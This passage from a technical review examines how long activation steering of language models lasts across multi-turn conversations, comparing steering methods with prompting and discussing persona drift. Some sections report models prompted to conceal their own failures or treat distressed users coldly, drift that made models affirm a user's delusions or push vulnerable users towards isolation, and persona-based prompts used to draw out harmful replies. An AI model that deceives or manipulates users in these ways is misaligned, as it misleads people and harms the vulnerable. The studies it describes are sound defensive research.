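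The published table gives the effect only at the start and end of the conversations. If the effect fell in a straight line between them, CAA's average would be 21 points, and its starting figure of 34 would be about 60% too high. On the same assumption, the starting figure would be 18% too high for Linear-AcT and 8% too high for CCS. The starting figures include turns 2 and 3, so if the effect had begun to fall by then, a score from the first turn alone would overstate the average by more. The experiment therefore supports the claim that single-turn tests overstate the effectiveness of steering, but the size of the error depends heavily on the method.

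These percentages are also less certain than they would be with 90 independent replies, because the replies come from only 30 conversations and five concepts. Each concept supplies 18 of the 90 replies, so a single concept can change a percentage by up to 20 points. CCS's fall of 13 points could therefore come from one concept, but CAA's fall of 26 points must involve at least two.

### Whether CAA had a fair test

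The researchers developed the winning method themselves. It had two more settings to tune than CAA and drew on activations from 50 concepts. These advantages don't invalidate the comparison, since using more data is part of how the method works, but an independent replication would be more useful than usual here.

Steering strength is a more specific concern. The single-turn tuning gave CAA a higher strength than CCS for four of the five concepts:

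| Concept | CAA | CCS |
|---|---|---|
| Textures | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Islands and other places | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Mathematics | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Criticism of art | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Drug regulation | 0.2 | 0.6 |

At a strength of 1.0, the added vector is as long as the activation it changes. If the conversations used these settings, CAA was steering the model much more strongly, and a lower strength might have kept its replies fluent for longer while expressing the concept less. The same tuning rule applied to both methods, and a cleaner vector may need less strength. But the experiment doesn't show how much of CCS's advantage came from its direction and how much from its strength. Running CAA at several strengths for all 20 turns would separate the two effects.

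Xenos and colleagues also ran the long conversations on only one model. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B only on single replies, where CCS also beat the other steering methods.

### What the joint score misses

After the first turn, the researchers dropped the rating for relevance to the user's request. The AxBench judge receives only one request and one reply, so it can't rate whether a reply fits a request like "say more about that", which refers to an earlier turn. A judge with access to the whole conversation could have rated relevance in later turns too.

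The omission matters because steered text can be fluent and express the concept without answering the user. In a single-turn example from the paper, using the same model, the user asked for a total profit percentage based on four quarterly figures. Steered with Linear-AcT towards accountability, the model wrote a short reflection on personal choices and social structures that didn't mention profits. The judge gave it 1 for concept, 2 for fluency and 0 for relevance. AxBench's overall score for this reply is 0, but the joint score would count it as a success. The 80% for CCS at the end is therefore an upper limit on the share that passed all three tests, and the true share may be much lower.

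The fluency rating can also miss repetition between turns, because the judge is given only the current reply. The judge is told to score repetitive text 0, so a reply that keeps repeating a sentence should get 0, but a reply that copied the previous one word for word could still get full marks. The measures of reuse described earlier would detect the copying.

The judge's strictness about fluency matters less here, because the joint score accepts a 1 as well as a 2.

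The script may also have helped the concept persist. Every follow-up sent the model back to its earlier text, which was often about the concept. *DIAL* used ten unrelated requests instead and found that the concept faded. The two experiments used different steering methods, so the script is only one possible explanation for the difference.

### How steering persists through the KV cache

The vector acts on one token at a time, but its effects can reach tokens that the model writes many turns later. One way is through the stored results of earlier computation:

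1. At the steered layer, which is layer 21 in Qwen3-8B, the model's activation h for the current token becomes h + αv. The layers below have already processed this token, so nothing changes there.
2. The addition travels up through the remaining layers. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested this on short word tasks by adding a vector at one layer and subtracting it again at a later one. For all 14 vectors, across two models, the subtraction removed the steering effect unless it came late in the network. Most of the layers in between were therefore still relying on the vector itself.
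3. Each later layer computes a key and a value for the token. The key determines how much attention later tokens pay to it, and the value is the information they copy from it. If W is the matrix that produces the keys, and leaving out the normalisation step, the key changes from Wh to Wh + αWv. The value changes in the same way.
4. The model stores these keys and values in the KV cache and does not compute them again.
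5. In the next turn, every new token compares its own query with the stored keys and takes a weighted average of the stored values. It therefore picks up some of the earlier steering in addition to the vector that the researchers add to it directly.

In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) describe the same spread to higher layers and later tokens, and warn that small changes can build up into "oversteering". They offer this as an intuition and did not measure it in conversations.

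An invented example shows how the dose could grow while α stays fixed. Suppose steering adds 3 units of the concept directly to each token, and a token that attended only to steered text would gain 1 more unit. Early in the first reply, most of the context is the user's request. If a tenth of the attention goes to steered tokens, the total is 3.1 units. By turn 20, the context contains up to 5,700 tokens of steered replies. If they receive nine tenths of the attention, the total is 3.9 units. A strength that was just tolerable at turn 1 could then be too high.

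This accumulation is limited because a change moves up at least one layer each time attention carries it from one token to another, so a chain of such steps ends at the top of the network. Any later token can still attend directly to the original steered tokens, however far back they are.

A steered token in the cache may work somewhat like an extra instruction. *One Token Can Be Enough* proves that, under certain conditions, changing one existing token can give an attention component exactly the same output as adding a new token to the prompt. The proof covers one layer with everything else held fixed, and it relies on a specially constructed change that an ordinary steering vector would at best approximate.

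### How steering persists through the text

Steered replies also remain in the conversation as text, which the model tends to imitate. Because text enters at the first layer of the network, each imitation can prompt another, without a limit like the one on the cache.

Repetition can sustain itself in this way without any steering. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), which proposes a way to stop such loops, notes that once a loop begins, the model's own output reinforces it, often for dozens or hundreds of tokens. These loops are especially visible in long chats and small models. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) tested the reinforcement directly in two models that listen and speak at the same time. The researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not occurred before, and found that the more often they inserted it, the more often the models said it over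 the next 20 seconds.

Xenos and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and no repetition penalty, so nothing in their procedure would interrupt such a loop once repeating a phrase became the most probable continuation. Greedy decoding can't be the whole explanation, because the unsteered model stayed fluent for all 20 turns under the same settings. But random sampling or a repetition penalty might have broken some of CAA's loops, and many deployed chat models use one or both. CAA's collapse may be more severe here than in practice.

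The methods that began with many faulty replies also lost the largest share of their fluency. RepE and CAA began at 39% and 65% fluent and kept 15% and 20% of that fluency by the end. CCS and Linear-AcT began at 98% and 83% and kept 85% and 92%. One would expect this pattern if faults in the text lead to more faults, but also if a vector that damages single replies leaves a more damaging cache, so it doesn't show which process was responsible.

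### Telling the two apart

A direct test would take a steered conversation up to turn 19 and have the model write the twentieth reply twice, with steering active both times. The model would write one reply using its original cache and the other using a cache rebuilt by processing the same text without steering. Because the text is identical, any average difference in fluency must come from the cache. If both replies break down to the same extent, the text and the current steering are enough to explain the breakdown.

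Xenos and colleagues write that the other methods degrade "under persistent KV caching", but they kept the cache in every conversation they report, so their experiment does not isolate the cause of the collapse.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, did run the separating comparison, for a different outcome. They built a steering vector from passages about pleasant and unpleasant states. In each session, the model wrote six short passages about each of two zones with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7". Steering was on for one zone and off for the other. The researchers then switched it off altogether and asked the model to choose a zone. They measured the choice as

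m = log p(steered zone) − log p(unsteered zone)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each name.

They computed m once with the original cache and once with a cache recomputed from the same transcript without steering. In their main model, OLMo-2-32B, more positive steering raised m even with the recomputed cache, so the words were enough to affect the choice. It raised m further with the original cache, so the cache had an effect of its own.

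To test whether the cache matters only in combination with text that steering had produced, Berg and Kaiser had the model write all the passages without steering and applied the vector only while building the cache. The effect was of similar size. It also persisted when the model's replies were empty, and vectors in random directions had much smaller effects. The cache effect was robust in five of the seven models they tested, all except Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B.

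*Latent Introspection* (2026) uses a similar design. The researchers injected a concept vector while the model built the cache for the first exchange, removed the vector, and then asked the model about the injection. The text of that exchange was fixed, so any sign of detection had to come from the cache.

These experiments show that a steered cache can influence later turns, but they tested a choice between two names rather than 20 turns of fluent prose. Berg and Kaiser chose a strength low enough for the text to stay coherent. In a check more relevant to possible damage, they asked the models to repeat an earlier passage word for word after steering. Most did so about as accurately at high strengths as at low ones, but Gemma-3-27B and Mistral-Small-24B became substantially less accurate. Strong steering may therefore make the history harder for some models to use.

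The best evidence that the cache matters little comes from Vitenko's *VERS*, which steers reasoning models at paragraph breaks. Vitenko ran 789 finished answers through the model twice, with and without steering, and compared the probability of every token. Immediately after a steered break, a token's probability typically changed by a factor of 793. For the other tokens, which steering could reach only through the cache, the typical ratio between the two probabilities was 1.00, and 99.1% lay between 0.8 and 1.2.

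However, only about 1% of the tokens directly followed a steered break, whereas the conversations in Xenos and colleagues were steered at every generated token. Vitenko suggests that the edits may not have accumulated because the steering was sparse, and cites work by Kang and colleagues in which steering at every token made the output incoherent after a few turns. The *VERS* measurement also covers single answers, without a second user message.

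The remedy depends on whether most of the damage comes from the cache or from the text of earlier replies. If it comes from the cache, a service could process the history again without steering before each reply. By turn 20, this would mean recomputing up to 5,700 tokens of earlier replies as well as the user's messages. If it comes from the text, recomputing would not help, because the model could still copy the faulty sentences. The service would have to prevent those sentences, for example with a lower steering strength or a penalty on repeated sequences.

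## Steering compared with prompting as a conversation lengthens

The experiments so far mostly compare a steered model with the same model without steering. But a user who wants a model to mention islands can also ask for this in the prompt. Even if the effect of steering fades over a conversation, steering may still be the better choice when the effect of a written instruction fades faster.

### The single-turn ranking

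Prompting has usually outperformed steering in single replies about a given subject. ReFT-r1, the best steering method that Wu and colleagues tested, learns its steering vector from example replies. It averaged 0.543 on AxBench's overall score, compared with 0.894 for prompting. The two methods scored similarly at one layer of the smaller Gemma 2 model (0.633 for ReFT-r1 and 0.698 for prompting). On the larger model, prompting scored about 1.07, while ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 at one layer and 0.401 at the other.

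GPT-4o mini wrote a separate prompt for each concept. It had to make the model refer to the concept even where this seemed out of place, and it could add examples. Steering had a different advantage, because the researchers tuned its strength for each concept, whereas GPT-4o mini had one attempt at each prompt.

Prompting may not outperform steering on subjects unlike islands. Xenos and colleagues also found that prompting did better on AxBench with all three of their models, but steering with CCS did better than prompting on emotions, personality traits and truthfulness. However, their prompt was a single short instruction, and for emotions and personality traits they chose the steering strength using the same requests they used for the final scores.

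The method in *DIAL* has since matched prompting on AxBench. It scored 1.059 when steering the larger Gemma 2 model on 500 concepts outside its training data, compared with 1.049 for prompting. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.027 to 0.047, so the single-turn test can't distinguish the two methods.

### How DIAL steers

DIAL trains a small network, called an adapter, to reproduce the effect of a prompt by editing activations. The training target comes from the model itself. For each request, the model computes the probability of every possible next token twice, once with the instruction in its input and once without. A formula then combines the two:

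combined probability ∝ (probability without)^(1 − a) × (probability with)^a

The sign ∝ means that the probabilities are finally rescaled to add up to 1. The adherence level, a, sets how strongly the instruction affects the output. At a = 1 the result is the ordinary prompted model, and at a = 2 the instruction's effect is exaggerated. Suppose the instruction raises the probability of "beach" from 0.1 to 0.4, so the probability of all other words, treated as one option, falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Then a = 2 gives 0.4² / 0.1 = 1.6 for "beach" and 0.6² / 0.9 = 0.4 for the rest. After rescaling, the probability of "beach" is 0.8.

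The adapter learns to produce these probabilities while the model's input contains only the request. It works at one layer, and reads the instruction separately, along with the 16 activations it edited most recently. For each token it computes a direction u of length 1 and a threshold τ, and changes the activation to

h' = h + max(0, τ − u·h) × u

where u·h is how far the activation already lies along the direction. In the earlier example of a cheerful tone, let u = (1, 0) and τ = 6. The activation (3, 4) moves to (6, 4), as it did under CAA. But (7, 4) is already past the threshold and stays where it is, whereas CAA moved it to (10, 4). A second step then brings the activation's length back towards its original value.

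DIAL is much more elaborate than a fixed steering vector, and plain difference-of-means steering scored only 0.322 at the same layer of the same model. DIAL's results in long conversations are therefore weak evidence of how long a CAA vector's effect would last.

### Ten turns with one instruction

The ten-turn test used concepts that were new to the adapter, and DIAL steered at level 2. In the prompting condition, the instruction appeared only in the first user message.

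The test also included DIAL-LoRA, which uses the same training target but fine-tunes the model by adding small trained matrices to its weights. A line of text at the start of the model's first reply specifies the concept and the adherence level.

| Method | Concept, turn 1 | Concept, turn 2 | Concept, turn 10 | Overall, turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Prompting | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
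| DIAL-LoRA | 1.62 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

At turn 10, the unsteered model's concept score was 0.16. Prompting raised the score by 0.04, while DIAL raised it by 0.53. If the unsteered model also scored about 0.16 at turn 1, DIAL retained 38% of its turn-1 effect and prompting retained 3%.

DIAL-LoRA had the highest concept score at turn 1 and the lowest at turn 2. Its changed weights acted on every token, but the name of the concept appeared only in the text. DIAL seems to have benefited because its adapter received the concept again at each token.

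This also makes the comparison uneven, because the prompt stayed at the start while the conversation grew longer. Level 2 also exaggerates the instruction. At level 1, which corresponds to an ordinary prompt, DIAL's overall score on single replies was only 0.757.

The prompted model's concept score fell from 1.44 to 0.64 after one exchange, when the instruction was still recent, so the drop may not mean that the model lost track of it. The instruction was attached to the first request, and the model could reasonably have applied it to that request alone.

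### Repeating the instruction every turn

A second version of the test removes much of this imbalance. It puts the prompt in every user message and the DIAL-LoRA line at the start of every reply. The scores at turn 10 were:

| Method | Concept | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| DIAL alone | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Repeated prompt | 1.27 | 1.34 |
| DIAL-LoRA with repeated line | 1.35 | 1.36 |
| Repeated prompt plus DIAL | 1.62 | 1.47 |

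Repeating the prompt raised prompting's overall score from 0.25 to 1.34, far above that of DIAL alone. *DIAL* concludes that in both versions, steering every token preserves the concept better than relying on the prompt alone. In the second version, this is true only when steering is combined with prompting. Adding steering to the repeated prompt raised the concept score by 0.35 and the overall score by 0.13, so the two methods are not simply substitutes.

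Repeating a prompt every turn leaves ten copies in the context by turn 10, which take up space and computation. DIAL adds no text to the conversation, and in one widely used serving system it kept 96% to 99% of the model's normal throughput.

### Why an early instruction fades

The usual explanation for drift from a prompted instruction is that the model pays less attention to the instruction as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to Li and colleagues (2024), who found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation and suggested that the instruction loses influence because it competes with a growing amount of other text.

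Suppose an instruction has 100 tokens and the first request has 50. If attention were spread evenly, the instruction would get 67% of it at the start of the first reply. After nine more exchanges of 200 tokens each, it would get about 5%. Real models don't spread attention evenly, so the figures illustrate only the direction of the change. Li and colleagues also proposed guaranteeing the system prompt a minimum share of attention, a remedy that follows from this account.

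This dilution can't explain why DIAL faded, because its adapter attends only to the instruction and to 16 recent activations, however long the conversation is. DIAL probably faded because the adapter had trained only on single replies, so the activations in later turns were unfamiliar. When the researchers put one to four unrelated earlier turns in front of half the training requests, the overall score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns, about as good as repeating the prompt. This took roughly three times as much training (12.0 GPU-hours instead of 4.06). The same change did not help DIAL-LoRA when its line appeared only once, and its score ended at 0.12.

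### When reminders help

Leins and colleagues tested how well reminders work when they come less often than every turn. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every fourth message, four judge models rated from 0 to 54 how strongly the latest messages showed ADHD symptoms.

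Some conversations had reminders at three fixed points. In others, a reminder came only when the rating had moved too far from its first value. The last column shows how much each intervention slowed the decline, measured from the second rating onwards.

| Intervention | First rating | Last rating | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Two-sentence reminder, fixed times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
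| Two-sentence reminder, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona description, fixed times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona description, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Correction written for the specific drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Sending reminders only after drift occurred brought no clear overall benefit, and the median conversation needed four or five reminders, compared with three on the fixed schedule. Leins and colleagues point out that a reminder triggered by drift always comes after the model's behaviour has started to deteriorate.

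The reminder's content mattered more. In the most effective intervention, another model compared each symptom's current rating with its first and wrote a few sentences about which symptoms the student was showing too much or too little. Neither *DIAL* nor Xenos and colleagues compared steering with this kind of prompt, which might be a much stronger baseline than a fixed instruction.

Each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply. On the fixed schedule, ratings barely changed across intervals that included a reminder (−0.55 points for the short version and +0.82 for the full description). They fell by about 5 points across the other intervals, although these include the steep early decline before any reminder. This suggests that a reminder works mostly while it is in the context, which would also explain why a prompt in every message remained so effective in the DIAL test.

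Leins and colleagues did not measure attention, so their study is weaker evidence about it. Some of the decline may have happened because the conversation moved on. A student who has already described losing their homework has less reason to mention it again, and the judges saw only the latest four messages. A reminder could bring the symptoms back under either explanation.

### A system prompt over twenty turns

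In the twenty-turn test by Xenos and colleagues, the prompt's effect faded much more slowly than steering did. The system prompt told the model to focus on the concept throughout its responses. The joint score fell from 91% at the start to 71% at the end. Every reply in both periods was fluent, so the drop came entirely from weaker expression of the concept. With the unsteered model's 2% subtracted from both scores, the prompt retained 78% of its initial effect (69 of 89 points).

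Two differences from the DIAL test may explain the slower decline. The word "throughout" made clear that the instruction applied to later replies, and the scripted follow-up questions may have helped prompting as well as steering. The effect of an instruction given once can therefore last for many turns or almost disappear after one, depending on its wording and what the user asks next.

CCS ended at 80%, which Xenos and colleagues describe as overtaking the system prompt, but its 9-point lead is small enough to come from a single concept. Part of the change in ranking also comes from the change in scoring. Prompting was clearly ahead of CCS on single AxBench replies from the same model, but on the more lenient joint score the two were already about level in the first three turns (91% and 93%).

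### Steering's effect and its rank

The DIAL experiment allows the clearest comparison between early and late turns because it used the same concepts and judges at every turn. Between turn 1 and turn 10, DIAL's concept score fell by more than half, but its lead over a prompt given once grew from 0.11 to 0.49. A single-turn test would therefore have overstated how strongly DIAL expressed the concept later in the conversation and understated its advantage over that prompt.

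The second half of this depends on giving the prompt only once. The two prompting conditions are identical at turn 1, so DIAL also starts 0.11 ahead of the repeated prompt, but by turn 10 it is 0.58 behind. The single-turn test overstated both DIAL's effect and its rank relative to the repeated prompt.

The relevant comparison depends on who controls the conversation. A company that runs a chat service can add an instruction to every message without the user seeing it, so it should compare steering with a repeated prompt. A prompt given once is the better comparison when a user states a preference at the start and expects the model to remember it. The user did not argue against the instruction in either test, and such arguments could weaken a prompt and a steering vector to different degrees.

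## Honesty, compassion and the assistant persona over longer conversations

Steering against an opposing prompt is a harder test of whether its effect lasts. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues gave a model a system prompt that told it to hide its mistakes or to treat upset users coldly, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. The prompt stayed in place throughout the conversation, so the model should have gone back to obeying it if steering weakened over time. The model did not revert within five turns of questioning about its mistakes or ten turns with a distressed user.

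### Three ways to steer a token

To find each direction, Herbster and colleagues had the model write a good and a bad reply in each of 50 scenarios and averaged the activations over each reply. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to separate the good replies from the bad. The resulting direction is close to the CAA vector. On Llama-3.3-70B, the cosine similarity between them averaged 0.94 for honesty and 0.99 for compassion, where 1 means identical directions.

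The classifier also provides a boundary, m, between honest and dishonest activations. Let u be the direction scaled to length 1, and let ρ = u·h be how far an activation h lies along it. The three methods use these quantities differently:

- Fixed addition adds the same vector to every token: h' = h + αv. The vector v points along u, and its length is the gap between the honest and dishonest averages.
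- Target projection moves a token only if ρ is below m: h' = h + (s − ρ)u. The target is s = μ + ασ, where μ is the honest average and σ is the standard deviation of the honest replies.
- Mirror projection also acts only below m, and reflects the token across the boundary: h' = h + 2α(m − ρ)u.

Suppose u = (1, 0), the dishonest average is 2, the honest average is 6, σ is 0.5 and the boundary is 4. The gap between the averages is 4, so v = (4, 0). With α = 1, the activation h = (3, 4) changes as follows:

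- Fixed addition: (3, 4) + (4, 0) = (7, 4).
- Target projection: s = 6 + 0.5 = 6.5, so the activation moves to (6.5, 4).
- Mirror projection: the activation is 1 unit below the boundary, so it moves up by 2 units to (5, 4).

The methods differ more clearly when tokens start in different places. This table shows only the first coordinate:

| Start | Fixed addition | Target projection | Mirror projection |
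|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 6.5 | 5 |
| 3.9 | 7.9 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

Fixed addition pushes even a token that is already on the honest side. Mirror projection barely moves a token just below the boundary, while target projection moves it all the way to the target.

The honesty experiments used much higher strengths: 4 for fixed addition and mirror projection, and 36 for target projection. In the example, fixed addition would move the token at 3 to 19, mirror projection would move it to 11, and target projection would move it to 24. A strength of 36 is less extreme than it sounds because σ is calculated from averages over whole replies, which vary less than single tokens.

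### Results on single replies

An LLM judge rated the target trait and the coherence of each reply from 0 to 100. For honesty, the judge also knew what the model had done wrong, so a reply that left it out counted as dishonest. Herbster and colleagues chose the layer and strength that gave the highest trait score while keeping at least 90% of the coherence of the unsteered model under a good prompt. On Llama-3.3-70B, the results were:

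| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Malicious prompt, fixed addition | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| Malicious prompt, target projection | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Malicious prompt, mirror projection | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

Fixed addition raised honesty by 51 points, closing 74% of the gap between the malicious and the good prompt. For compassion, it closed 95% of the gap. These results may be slightly too high, since the researchers selected the settings by their measured scores.

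Much of the honesty effect came from steering the prompt. Fixed addition raised honesty by 51 points when the researchers steered both the prompt and the reply, but by 14 points when they steered only the reply. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts generating its reply. If so, this could help the effect last, because a model that keeps its KV cache would continue using the weakened instruction in later turns.

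### Several turns of questions or distress

For the multi-turn test, Herbster and colleagues kept the settings they had chosen using single replies. Unsteered copies of the same model played the users.

In 20 honesty scenarios of five turns each, the steered model played someone responsible for a serious failure, such as publishing a live access key or installing Volkswagen's emissions-cheating device. In each turn, the user asked about a different concealed aspect of the failure and pressed further when the model played it down. In 40 compassion conversations of ten turns each, the user played someone in emotional distress. Each version of the model continued its own conversation, so the test measured the total effect of steering.

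All three methods maintained honesty and compassion throughout. Coherence also held in the honesty conversations. In the compassion conversations, it held under the two selective methods but declined under fixed addition.

According to the paper, conversations steered toward honesty closely matched those with an honest prompt. On single replies, steering had scored 16 to 31 points lower on honesty than the honest prompt, so the single-turn test may even have understated the effect. But the scenarios were different, and a model has less room to omit things when the user asks directly about one hidden fact at a time.

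The researchers repeated the experiment on Qwen3.6-27B and again found that the traits held. They show the turn-by-turn scores in graphs but give no table and no test of whether the effect changed between turns. With 20 scenarios, a modest decline in honesty could be hard to tell from chance.

### How to measure repetition

The methods differed most in how much the model repeated itself. Herbster and colleagues used two measures of repetition between turns:

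- The sentence reuse rate is the share of sentences in a reply that closely resemble a sentence from an earlier turn. A separate model turns each sentence into a vector, and two sentences match if their cosine similarity is above 0.8. This also catches close paraphrases.
- Cross-turn 4-gram repetition is the share of different four-word sequences in a reply that also occurred in an earlier turn.

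For example, "I am sorry you feel this way" contains four sequences of four consecutive words. If an earlier reply included "I am sorry you had a bad day", one of the four, "I am sorry you", is a match, so the repetition is 25%.

A longer history raises both measures even without steering. Suppose a common phrase has a 5% chance of appearing in any given reply. The chance that it has already appeared rises from 5% at turn 2 to 37% (1 − 0.95⁹) at turn 10, even though the model hasn't become more repetitive.

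An honest model that answers five questions about the same failure will naturally repeat some facts, but an evasive one may not. The model with the honest prompt is therefore a better comparison for repetition than the model with the malicious prompt.

Under both threats, fixed addition caused the most repetition, followed by target projection and then mirror projection. In the honesty conversations, mirror projection caused about as much repetition as the honest prompt alone.

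Another measure counted four-word sequences repeated within a single reply, so a longer conversation history doesn't automatically raise it. In the compassion conversations, this repetition rose from about 4% to about 18% under fixed addition and stayed level under mirror projection. In the honesty conversations, it stayed below 5% for all three methods.

Coherence ratings alone would not have shown part of this problem. In the honesty conversations, the model repeated earlier turns more under fixed addition than under the other methods, but its coherence score stayed steady.

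### Traits that outlast the quality of the text

These results count against any general claim that steered traits fade over a conversation. Fixed addition damaged the text without weakening the trait. This fits the 20-turn test by Xenos and colleagues, in which the concept persisted under CAA, which is almost the same method, while fluency collapsed.

The damage was much milder here, possibly because the conversations were at most half as long and the model was much larger. It may also have helped that Herbster and colleagues sampled words at random, at a moderate temperature of 0.6, instead of using greedy decoding, which does nothing to break repetitive loops.

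Fixed addition may also become excessive once the history contains several compassionate replies, which already encourage the model to write another. The activations are consistent with this, since the model's average position along the steering direction stayed far beyond that of the unsteered model with a good prompt under fixed addition, but moved towards it under the selective methods.

The persistence of honesty and compassion is consistent with the fading that *DIAL* found. *DIAL* used ten unrelated requests, which gave the model little reason to mention the steered concept. Here, every turn called for the trait, because the user either asked about the failure or described more distress. The honesty vector might have a weaker effect if the user talked about something else for eight turns before returning to the failure.

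Herbster and colleagues also steered models in the game Among Us, in which impostors hidden among a crew have to lie to win. Without steering, the crew won 49% of games. When the researchers steered only the impostors towards honesty, the crew won 95% with target projection and 80% with mirror projection. This suggests the effect lasts in long interactions where lying is useful, although the win rate doesn't measure how honesty changed from turn to turn.

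The researchers attribute the higher win rates to honesty because, they write, the two methods do not measurably reduce the model's abilities. Their other tests contradict this for target projection. On the same model, honesty steering with target projection lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 82% to 66%. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, their summary of the work, reports that on ordinary requests a judge preferred replies steered with target projection to unsteered replies only about 9% of the time, compared with about 42% for mirror projection. Some of the 95% win rate with target projection may therefore reflect impostors who played badly. The 80% win rate with mirror projection is better evidence that honesty persisted.

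Target projection did so badly on ordinary requests because many neutral tokens on Llama lie just below the honesty boundary. The method moves them all the way to a distant target, as it does with the token at 3.9 in the example. In their summary, the researchers were only about 40% confident that such steering could stay on permanently without tuning for each use.

### Drift away from the assistant persona

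An unsteered model can also change over a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied drift away from the helpful, professional character that chat models have by default, which they call the Assistant. They looked for a direction in activation space that shows how close a model is to this character.

They gave Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B prompts to play 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost. For each character, the model answered 240 questions under five different prompts, which gave 1,200 replies. A judge removed the replies that were not in character, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest. They also recorded the model answering as itself, and computed

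Assistant Axis = average as the Assistant − average across the characters

The Assistant Axis is a difference of means, as in CAA, but it contrasts one persona with hundreds of others. As a check, the researchers looked for the direction along which the characters varied most, without using the Assistant's replies. In all three models, this direction was similar to the Assistant Axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer. Consultants and reviewers were near the Assistant's end, and ghosts and bards were near the other end.

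Lu and colleagues then followed unsteered models through conversations of up to 15 turns, with another language model as the user and 100 conversations in each of four areas. The models stayed close to the Assistant persona when they helped with code or writing. They drifted much further from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. This happened in all three models, whichever of three different models played the user.

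The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Requests for checklists, technical explanations or edits kept the model near the Assistant persona, while emotional disclosures and demands that it reflect on its own nature moved it away. Some of the apparent effect of conversation length may therefore come from the kinds of messages users send later on.

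A loss of compliance doesn't always mean that the persona has changed. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of persona drift in long coding sessions, tested a short exchange that reminded the model of its identity and demonstrated a required format. This exchange raised compliance with four other strict formats by 8.1 percentage points, but an exchange with the same structure and no mention of the persona worked just as well.

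Drift along the axis can lead to harmful answers. Lu and colleagues put a model into character in the first turn, then asked a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the second reply was harmful (absolute correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). The character also mattered, since a model playing an angel gave fewer harmful answers than one playing a demon, though both were about equally far from the Assistant.

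### Activation capping

To limit drift, Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which keeps the model's position on the axis from falling below a threshold. It uses the same formula as DIAL's main step, which raises any activation below the threshold to the threshold and leaves the others unchanged. But activation capping fixes the direction and threshold for each layer in advance, while DIAL's network computes new ones for each token.

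Capping a single layer had little useful effect, so the researchers capped 8 neighbouring layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama. They set the threshold at the 25th percentile of the positions in their recordings, which was close to the Assistant's average. With a threshold this close to the average, capping probably changes many tokens in ordinary replies, although Anthropic's *Assistant axis*, a summary for general readers, describes it as a light-touch intervention that acts only when activations leave their normal range.

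Lu and colleagues report that capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that tried to draw out harmful answers by giving the model a persona. Anthropic puts the reduction at roughly 50%. Average performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall. The researchers used these same tests to choose the layers and the threshold, so the result may be somewhat optimistic.

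The nearly 60% figure comes from single-turn prompts. The multi-turn evidence consists of individual conversations, which the researchers replayed with capping and the same user messages. In one, the unsteered Qwen told a user with growing delusions about AI consciousness that they were "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour. In others, the unsteered models encouraged emotionally vulnerable users to withdraw from other people, while the capped models suggested social contact.

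Replaying a conversation in this way doesn't measure the current-reply effect, because the history isn't fixed and includes the capped model's own earlier replies. It doesn't measure the total effect either, because the user's messages were written in response to the unsteered model. A real user whom the capped model had advised to call a friend might have answered differently, and the conversation might then have gone better or worse. Lu and colleagues report that the replayed messages did not badly disrupt the conversations. A handful of examples can show that capping sometimes prevents harm over many turns, but not how often it does.

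### Whether drift continues or settles

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift levels off as a conversation goes on. If it kept growing, a ten-turn test would be little use for predicting behaviour at turn 50. They gave a model and GPT-4.1 the same conversation history at each turn and compared the probabilities each assigned to the next tokens. Their measure, KL divergence, is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

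In one task, a model rewrote a passage for eight turns while the user made requests that conflicted with the original instructions. In another, models played customers of a shop or an airline. In both, the divergence fluctuated around a fairly stable level instead of rising steadily.

Dongre and colleagues interpret this as a restoring force that pulls a model back after it has drifted. To test the idea, they fitted the change from one turn to the next as a straight line:

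D(t + 1) − D(t) = a + b × D(t)

A negative b means high values tend to be followed by a fall. The divergence should settle at −a/b, where the change is zero. For Llama-3.1-70B in the rewriting task, a was 15.507 and b was −1.049, so the estimated level is 14.8.

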